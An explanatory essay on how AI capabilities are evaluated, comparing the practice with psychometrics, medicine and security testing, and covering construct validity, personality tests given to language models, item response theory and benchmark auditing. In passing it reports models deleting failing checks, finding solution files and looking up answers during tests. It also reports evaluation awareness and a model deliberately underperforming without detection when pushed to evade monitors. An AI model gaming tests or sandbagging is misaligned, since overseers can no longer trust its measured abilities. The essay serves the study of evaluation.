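# Evaluating new AI capabilities: what psychometrics, medicine, aviation and security testing can and cannot supply

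## What an AI evaluation is and what established testing relies on

An AI evaluation is a planned test meant to support a claim about what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations before they release a system, government institutes run them to judge risks, and researchers run them to compare systems. Most evaluations test large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and, given the right tools, operate a computer by themselves. The practice is so new that as late as January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Examiners, aircraft makers, drug regulators and security firms have been testing for far longer, and people who evaluate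 AI borrow from all of them.

### One evaluation, from claim to decision

In August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and attaches safeguards to each. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

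OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra next scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must write an exploit (code that turns a flaw into unauthorised access) for a publicly known flaw. The flaws or their solutions might have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, which makes the score less informative than it looks. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score depended on whether the model got code of its own choosing to run on the target. Astra did this far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The evaluators tested Astra with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems, which are wider than those ordinary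 customers get.

Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the host computer after the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an unprivileged user full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on September 3 with, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), automatic monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's conclusion still required judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert tests in *Path to Astra* cover one browser and one operating system.

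### The vocabulary

A capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, as distinct from what it usually does. Elicitation is the effort to bring out that performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training, and the Daybreak Blue permissions were part of it. Across the field, it is therefore easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. For example, one working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but a failed attempt proves little because a better prompt might have succeeded.

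Adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions used for the final score also distorts that score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to divide their questions into separate sets: a handful for exploration, perhaps 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the rest kept unseen for the final score.

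ExploitBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare many systems. Each task or question is called an item. The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface to support a levelling rod and measured other heights from it (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them, and no model can improve on a perfect score.

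OpenAI's evaluators used 20 flaws in V8 to learn about a general ability to break into protected systems, which they could not observe directly. Such a property is called a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps from a construct to a published result, any of which can be weak. In its example, the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the claim is what the researchers then conclude about reasoning.

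Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and use of a test score. The American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing define it in nearly those words, and Shepard (2016) stresses that their definition combines interpretation and use into one idea. A test is therefore valid only for a particular interpretation and use. A score on ExploitBench may be good evidence that one model handles known flaws better than another, but poor evidence that either could attack a system nobody has broken before. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, illustrates this with a quiz question. Naming the capital of Laos from memory and picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane both seem to test geography, but they are different tasks.

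In testing, reliability is the consistency of a score across repetitions, items or graders, while in engineering it is the probability that a thing works without failure for a stated time. A model that solves a task in half its attempts, week after week, has a reliable score in the testing sense, although it fails too often to be reliable in the engineering sense.

### Six things that older tests take for granted

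Established fields can usually rely on six conditions when they test something, though none holds perfectly in any field. How well a field's methods transfer to AI depends on how many of these conditions still hold there.

Testers in established fields start from a defined property or specification. A bathroom scale, for example, measures weight, which has an agreed definition. AI evaluators often lack that starting point. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, and found that 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

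Established tests also have a reference population or standard. A doctor can judge a child's height from a growth chart because other people measured thousands of children of the same age. Language models have no such chart, and only about a third of the reviewed articles included a human score for comparison. Comparing a model's score with a human's assumes that a person and a model of equal ability would answer in the same pattern, which is called measurement invariance.

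Established testing relies on the test object staying the same. A driver, for example, uses the same brakes in the afternoon that a mechanic passed in the morning. A language model is less stable, since different suppliers may run the same model with different settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a faulty set-up can change a model's behaviour in ways that total scores don't show. The way models are measured also changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions against comparing most scores with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets have changed.

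Established testing relies on test conditions that resemble use. A driving test takes place on public roads, among other drivers, though Batalis notes that most of us know someone who passed and still drives badly. AI benchmarks are usually further from use. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than one in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. Some borrow questions from AIME, a mathematics contest that pupils take without calculators. The numbers in those questions are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Makers of medical devices narrow the gap between test and use by declaring an intended use, which a general-purpose model does not have.

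Established testing often assumes that the subject does nothing to influence the result. A steel beam bends by the same amount whether or not an engineer is measuring it. Pupils cram from past papers, but examiners have long planned for that. Language models go further. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists models that look up the answers online, remove the checks that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

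Finally, a threshold ties the result to a decision. A person who cannot read a number plate at the set distance does not get a driving licence. OpenAI's Critical level is also a threshold, but it is defined in words, so people have to judge whether a model meets it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such company policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. A few developers, including xAI and Magic, do use benchmark scores as triggers, but these scores measure capability, and nobody has shown how to convert them into a probability of harm.

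### No exception, with special difficulties

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument that AI should follow the older fields. Generative systems produce text, images or other content, and include language models. The eleven researchers, from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, several universities and elsewhere, observe that people trust bridges, medicines and food because somebody tested them rigorously, and say AI products are "no exception". They draw three lessons from other fields.

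One is that measurements must track performance in the real world, which means testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. AI evaluators had barely begun this work when the paper appeared. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

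Testers must also keep refining both their measures and their idea of what they are measuring, as physicists did with temperature. The car industry, a fuller example, at first blamed crashes on drivers, and the response was driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising. Attention then moved to the vehicle, to seat belts and to "crashworthiness", which made the manufacturer responsible for how a car performs in a crash. In Europe, crashworthiness later grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. It took decades of accidents and argument to define what the car industry should test, which weakens any contrast between older fields with clear targets and AI with vague ones.

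The remaining lesson concerns institutions. Ralph Nader and other advocates campaigned successfully for the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which led to the agency now known as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency enforced standards and measured braking and handling, and by the early 1980s its work had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres. Nader claimed in 1985 that such programmes had saved more than 150,000 lives, and an agency report of 2015 put the total at 613,501 between 1960 and 2012. Both figures come from interested parties, and the second count starts six years before the Act, so it cannot measure the effect of the law alone. Neither figure separates the effect of testing from that of better engineering. They do suggest that sustained public investment in safety can save many lives. Evaluating AI is already expensive.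 A single run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of specialised-chip time for the open ones. Researchers could run the benchmarks of a few years earlier on a laptop within hours.

Weidinger and colleagues think generative AI differs from other products in three ways that make it difficult to evaluate. First, although people also put medicines and personal computers to unplanned uses, developers of generative AI deliberately leave the range of uses open, and evaluators drift towards vague targets such as "general intelligence". Second, the same input can lead to different answers, and it is hard to trace an answer back to a design choice. Third, people hold long social exchanges with these systems, which create risks that may change over months.

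Variable output is the mildest of these difficulties, because repeated trials and error estimates are a standard remedy, and patients in drug trials vary too. Long social interaction requires familiar but slow and expensive studies. Open-endedness is more serious, because without a list of uses nobody can say when the testing is complete. The list also omits a difficulty that has since become prominent, which is that the system being tested may deliberately influence the result. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

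One view is that AI evaluation is a new kind of problem, because older methods assume that the object being tested is stable and passive and has a known purpose, and none of this is true of an AI system. Another is that it is an immature version of an old problem, and that AI evaluation is roughly where car safety was before 1966. Some evidence clearly supports the second view. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which standard statistical methods could fix. A model that hides what it can do is better evidence for the first view, unless examiners or security testers have already learned to deal with subjects that do the same.

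## Personality and intelligence tests given to language models

Psychologists have long tested people who agree with almost any statement or try to look good, and they have developed ways to detect both. Language models read and write, so anyone can give one a questionnaire and score its answers. Researchers have done this with tests of intelligence, moral values, anxiety and much else, but most often with personality inventories based on the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Whether a model's score means the same as a person's depends on how psychologists made the test.

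### How psychologists build a test

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe how designers build a personality test. The designers choose the behaviour they want to describe and propose a construct to account for it, in this case five traits. They then write items that should reflect each trait. One item for openness is "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

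The designers give the items to a sample of the people the test is for, here English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They then use factor analysis to look for groups of answers that rise and fall together from person to person. If people who call themselves inventive also tend to call themselves original and curious, a single trait may lie behind all three answers. An item's factor loading is the strength of its link to a trait. Designers discard items that load weakly on the trait they are meant to measure or strongly on another. They check the remaining items on answers they had set aside, so that the test does not just fit the quirks of one sample.

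Then come checks of reliability. A common one is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items of a scale agree with each other, and which researchers usually accept from 0.7 upwards. Finally, the designers see whether the scores predict anything people do. For broad traits the link is modest. In humans, the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, according to Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

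*Large language model psychometrics*, a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), explains that psychologists interpret a raw score by comparing it with the scores of a reference sample, called the norm group. For example, an IQ of 100 is the average for people of about the same age.

### When a test can move to a new population

The simplest model of a single answer is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the answer to item i, such as a 4 on the five-point scale. ξ (xi) is the respondent's true level of the trait. λᵢ is the loading, or how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Formally, it is the covariance of the answer and the trait divided by the variance of the trait. αᵢ is the intercept, the typical answer of someone whose trait level is zero, and it is low for statements that few people endorse. εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word or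 a passing mood.

In symbols, measurement invariance means that group membership makes no further difference once the trait level is fixed:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of answers, y a particular trait level and g a group. If equally extraverted Germans and Brazilians respond differently to an item about parties, the item violates invariance, and a gap between the two countries' scores may not reflect a difference in extraversion. Psychologists check for this by estimating the α's and λ's separately in each group and testing whether they differ. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

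Sühr and colleagues apply the same condition to people and language models. They concede that nobody can prove a model lacks a personality, but researchers can test whether the equation that fits human answers also fits the model's. Without that evidence, they regard interpreting a model's score as a human trait as an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm and concluding from a reading of 0 that the robot has died.

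### A model that always answers 4

Personality inventories usually contain some reverse-scored items. In a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" counts towards the trait and "I keep my cool" counts against it, so the scorer subtracts answers to the second kind from 6. If a model answers 4 to everything, its answers to reverse-scored items become 2s, and it averages 3 when the two kinds are equally common. In one reference sample, human averages on the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66, so a researcher who compares averages would find the model's personality ordinary, even though its answers don't depend on the questions. The same model averages 3.6 if only two items in ten are reverse-scored, and 4 if none are.

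In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models. Five of them answered every item with the same number. The other models' answers depended partly on the items' content and partly on response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item.

The trait and the bias are easy to separate. If m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait and b the bias, the average answer to ordinary items is θ + b, and the average answer to reverse-scored items, before flipping, is 2m − θ + b. Subtracting the second average from the first, halving the result and adding m gives the trait. Adding the two averages, halving the sum and subtracting m gives the bias. For the model that always answers 4, both averages are 4, so with a midpoint of 3 the estimated trait is 3 and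 the bias is +1.

If traits drive the answers, respondents who score high on ordinary items should score low on reverse-scored ones. The correlations between the two were negative among about 21,000 people (−0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits) but positive among the models (0.61 to 0.81). Bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people.

This also helps to explain why earlier researchers found model personalities to be reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, some on personality and some on attitudes to risk. On those with few or no reverse-scored items, the models' answers agreed closely with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96). On balanced ones, the agreement fell to about zero. Psychologists invented reverse-scored items to catch people who agree with everything, and these items also reveal that tendency in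 models. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones, so newer models may do better still. But even these ten were more biased than the average person.

### One person or a population

Similar averages prove little, so Sühr and colleagues also compared loadings. They gave the 60 items of a Big Five inventory to a 2023 version of GPT-4 100 times. In a sample of 470 people, the item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on openness, so openness explained 36% of the variation in the answers (0.60 squared). For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6%, and the same item had a loading of 0.24 on neuroticism. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them in all 100 runs.

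This is a worked illustration with one item and one old model, and it includes no formal test of whether the loadings differ. More seriously, the human loading describes differences between 470 people, while the hundred runs came from a single model and differed because the software picks its words partly at random. If one person filled in the same questionnaire a hundred times, we would have little reason to expect the small day-to-day changes in their answers to follow the Big Five either. The result therefore shows that GPT-4's random variation lacks the human structure, but it doesn't show how one model differs from another.

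Sühr and colleagues treated a model as a population, which they acknowledge is disputable. The alternative was to treat each model as one person, but that requires a representative sample of models, and nobody has defined one. They had to choose between the two because factor analysis relies on correlations between answers, which cannot be calculated if every respondent gives the same answers.

Some researchers create variation in a model's answers by telling it to respond as a series of invented characters. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier team used this method and found high reliability and validity for a personality test in 8 of 18 models. Jung and colleagues object that such results may depend on the characters chosen. A good result could also mean only that the model plays characters well.

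Other studies, such as that of Meyer and colleagues, treat each model as an individual. But models are not independent in the way people are. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, so a sample may resemble a handful of large families more than a cross-section of a population. The population also changes quickly as developers replace old models, so norms would soon go out of date.

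When researchers use many models as respondents, they find a different structure from the human one. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects from empathy to mindfulness. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily a model endorsed statements about inner experience, and partly how socially desirable the statements were. Two models from the same company and generation, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro, were far apart on it. A difference between two models in "empathy" may therefore come largely from whether their training discourages them from claiming feelings. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a study of conversational agents, a short Big Five questionnaire also failed to reproduce the human structure. It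 produced no interpretable factors, and seven of its items loaded on no factor.

### Test scores and realistic behaviour

Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis because they also saw no good way to define a sample of models. They studied 17 models, mostly from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemini families, treating each as an individual and checking whether its test scores matched its behaviour. For each construct, they paired an established questionnaire with a task that people might realistically give to a model.

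| Construct | Questionnaire | Realistic task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, 22 items | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Use of gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, 8 items | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to white and Black users | Gap in prosperity between the recommended areas |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 30 items | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice in line with each moral value |

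Reliability was mixed. When items were reworded, most models changed their answers no more than the 144 human participants did. Changing the prompt's final colon to a question mark also made little difference to most models. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B then kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test.

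The scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism (0.47), respect for authority with a protective, condescending form of sexism (0.43), and concern for fairness negatively with hostility to women (−0.37). Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory behind the tests, but the evidence is weak. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to pass the usual two-sided test of significance, and none of these does.

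For all three constructs, the correlations between test score and behaviour were either weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more prejudice in their behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped reference letters. Larger models in a family generally scored as less racist on the questionnaire, but in the housing task, the gap between the areas recommended to white and to Black users grew with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family. On an index that combines seven measures such as income and unemployment, the gap was 0.86 for the smallest model and 3.21 for the largest.

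The measures of behaviour also have problems. The list of "communal" words, which writers stereotypically use for women, includes "her" and "him" but omits "his", and this alone raises the count in letters about women. The absolute sexism scores therefore mean little, although the ranking of the models may be less affected. Knowledge may also explain part of the housing result, because a small model that cannot tell rich neighbourhoods from poor ones cannot steer people towards either. Only 16 models completed the tasks. These weaknesses make it unsafe to conclude that test scores and behaviour are negatively correlated. Still, using the questionnaires as a substitute for observing a model at work would require a clearly positive correlation, and Jung and colleagues found none.

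One proposed explanation is that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers the model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. People also hide prejudice when answering questionnaires, but their scores on these particular tests still have some link with their behaviour.

### What human tests are still good for

Tests designed for people come with human results against which a model can be compared. Gemma 3 12B kept only 41% of its answers when Jung and colleagues reworded the morality items, which is within the human range. Without that comparison, the result would look like a serious fault. Questionnaires are also inexpensive to run, and psychologists have thought hard about what they should cover. Ye and colleagues defend using them on models by defining "personality" as only a systematic pattern in a model's output, with no claim about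 an inner life, and such patterns matter to people who use the model every day. This definition answers the objection that the tests mistake a machine for a person, but researchers must still show that the pattern exists outside the questionnaire.

The case for giving language models human tests is stronger for exams and ability tests than for personality tests, because the model has to perform a task, such as arithmetic, rather than describe itself. If a company wants software that answers tax questions, the software's score on a tax exam is useful whether or not it has anything like human intelligence. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights. In 2023, for example, OpenAI compared GPT-4's results on university entrance and law school tests with the distribution of human scores.

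Invariance matters again when an exam score is taken as evidence of wider ability. Bar examiners need not test whether people invent court cases, because someone who passes has usually learned not to. A model can pass the exam and still invent them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. The incident shows a failure that a high exam score would not rule out, although it does not show that exam results had misled the lawyers.

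Claims about intelligence go furthest beyond what the test items measure. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers argue that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on similar benchmarks. But all of these scores might just reflect model size and the amount of training data. An average score may also mean different things for different models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law raises a model's average far more than extra training in chemistry, and few people would call that a gain in general intelligence. Item response theory, which estimates ability and item difficulty separately, refines such scores, but it too requires invariance.

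Ranking requires less of a test than measurement does. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues therefore accept benchmarks as a way to rank models, provided that the models learned from the same data. People and language models never learn from the same data, so this argument does not support ranking them against each other.

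### Attempts to validate the tests on models

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing evidence. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave 13 items about Amazon's product recommendations to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, and to 248 people. The items covered how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. To create variation, they started each of 500 runs per model with a random answer to a random question and had the model continue from there. They conclude that the answers generally met the standard validity criteria, though LLaMA-2 fell short on one.

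This does not answer the objection. All 13 items are positively worded, and Meyer and colleagues found that bias produces high consistency on tests designed this way. A model that stays close to its random first answer would also look consistent. "Predictive validity" here means that answers about usefulness and ease of use predict answers about buying in the same run, not actual purchases. Even so, they explained less of the variation for GPT-4o (44.3%) than for people (59.9%). Ease of use had about three times the weight of usefulness in people (0.65 against 0.22), but usefulness had more weight in GPT-4o (0.46 against 0.30). Li and colleagues accept this as agreement with human results because all the weights are positive and statistically significant. They did not test for measurement invariance, which is a stricter condition.

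Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the Big Five was too broad, so they compared it with questions about intentions in a specific situation, such as how carefully the model means to turn over cards in a gambling game. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty about confidence, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and implicit bias. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across the first three tasks, close to the human figure of 0.47. The best Big Five result on any of these tasks was 0.07. On implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that stated a firmer intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this from studies of people who try to suppress a bias.

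When the questions and the task were then put in separate conversations, the link between a model's answers and its behaviour broke down for most models. It held up for honesty and implicit bias but disappeared for sycophancy. A model that can see its earlier answer tends to act in line with it, so the answer is more an influence on its behaviour than a measurement of it. This matters because a company that screens a model with a questionnaire will normally use it in new conversations.

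Sühr and colleagues propose developing tests for traits that distinguish AI systems from each other. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Social scientists have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. Their procedure, which does not require human subjects, is to define the idea explicitly, then build the instrument, and re-examine its validity for each new population and purpose.

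Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested the remedy. He wrote 300 items about model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. About half of the rating-scale items were reverse-scored. He found five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The test was good by psychology's internal standards, since the factors reappeared when he split the data in half and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

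Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five traits. On average, the models' self-reports correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of their replies. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI models, so the raters were not the main problem. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but even that is uncertain with only 25 models. It was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait on which human raters agreed most reliably. The problem therefore seems to be asking models about themselves, more than using traits borrowed from humans. To find out how cautious a model is, an evaluator has to give it doubtful requests and see how it responds.

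## Statistical models of exam scores applied to language models

Examination boards record which questions each candidate answers correctly, and statisticians use those records to estimate the candidate's ability in a subject such as algebra. The same methods suit language models because they need only a table of right and wrong answers. They also help with comparing candidates who sat different tests, a problem that AI evaluators share with examiners. Percentages are a poor basis for that comparison, because 70% on an easy test is a smaller achievement than 70% on a hard one.

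### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory places the ability of the test taker and the difficulty of each item on a single scale. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that a is 1 and ability is 1. On an item of difficulty 0, ability exceeds difficulty by 1, and σ(1) gives a 73% chance of a correct answer. On an item of difficulty 2, ability falls short by 1, and the chance is only 27%. When ability equals difficulty, it is 50%. The remaining number, a, is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. If a were 2, the chances on the same two items would be 88% and 12%.

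Statisticians cannot observe abilities, difficulties and discriminations directly, so they estimate them from a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each item. A computer searches for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. Statisticians have to choose where zero falls on the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. A four-parameter version of the formula adds a floor for lucky guesses, such as 25% on a question with four options, and a ceiling for slips by strong test takers.

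Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI by treating each benchmark as a single item. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula lets them compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks those two took. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

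Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to *Frontier Lag* (2026) fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A user cannot tell from such a number what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a related method but expresses ability as the time people need for the tasks that a model can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two methods, in which METR's unit is easier to interpret but Epoch can combine many more benchmarks because its index has no such unit.

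Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures everything a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The formula still predicted most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained 71% of the variation on average.

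### The mathematics of saturation

An answer is most informative when the examiner cannot guess the result beforehand. Statisticians measure the information in one answer as a²P(1 − P). The standard error of the ability estimate (its typical error) is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. For items with a discrimination of 1, the values are as follows.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Standard error with 100 items |
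|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 |

When ability is 4 above difficulty, an examiner needs about 14 items to learn as much as from one well-matched item. A saturated benchmark has this problem. If two models' abilities differ by 1 and the weaker one matches the difficulty of a 100-item benchmark, their expected scores are 50 and 73. If the weaker one is instead 4 above the difficulty, their expected scores are 98 and 99, and luck can easily reverse the order.

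Tests that are too hard have the same defect. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. They also suspect they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet.

More discriminating items don't prevent a benchmark from saturating. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much information at its own difficulty as an item with a discrimination of 1 (1.0 instead of 0.25), but only 0.001 when the model's ability is 4 units higher. A benchmark of highly discriminating questions that are all equally hard would therefore saturate abruptly. It would stay useful for longer if its questions covered a wide range of difficulty.

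### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing uses the same formula to avoid wasting questions. The examiner first calibrates a large bank of items on earlier test takers. Each test starts with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, a computer re-estimates the test taker's ability and picks the unused item that carries the most information at that level. The test stops when the standard error is small enough. With items of discrimination 1, reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 items if they are well matched to the test taker's ability and about 238 if they are all 2 units too easy.

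Zhuang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should replace fixed benchmarks with tests of this kind. Their case is good on cost. Models don't get tired, but every answer from a large model costs money, especially on long tasks.

The weak point is the item bank. Evaluators calibrate it on existing models, and a new model may be stronger than all of them. If the new model's ability is well above the hardest item, the bank has no item hard enough to measure it well. Each answer also counts for more in a short test, so a leaked question or a wrong answer key does more damage unless the examiner has already removed that item.

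### Finding faulty questions

Examiners have long looked for questions that strong candidates miss more often than weak ones, because the answer key to those questions may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) did this with 20,986 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks, which they gave to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Three of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, MATH and GSM8K, have factual answers. In the other four, models choose the best of several replies. Developers use these four to test AI judges and reward models, which score other models' answers.

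Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from about 16,300 items on which the results broadly matched the overall ranking. With those abilities fixed, they fitted the four-parameter formula to each item twice, first with the ceiling set at 1, so that a strong enough model always agrees with the answer key, and then with it set at 0, so that a strong enough model never does. They flagged an item if the second fit was better.

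This flagged 874 items, about 5% of those analysed. Of the 200 most suspicious, excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all the flagged items, 81% were either wrong or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Under 1% of items were flagged in GSM8K, compared with 32% in one part of RM-Bench, which pairs short answers with more detailed ones. One reference answer was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. In a geometry question, both options gave the correct angle, 37°, and differed only in layout.

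The main weakness is that GPT-5.4, not a human, labelled the keys as wrong, using other strong models' judgments. An error that strong models share would therefore look like an error in the key. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but the other models may share its mistakes. Some questions also lead strong models to the same wrong answer, which weak models avoid by luck, and the answers alone cannot distinguish such a question from one with a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore offer the flagged items as a list for people to review.

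The flagged items also help to detect contamination, because agreement with faulty answer keys can suggest that a model saw them in training. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have seen the keys, or it may just favour the same superficial features as the people who wrote them. Its developers have not released the training data that could show which explanation is correct.

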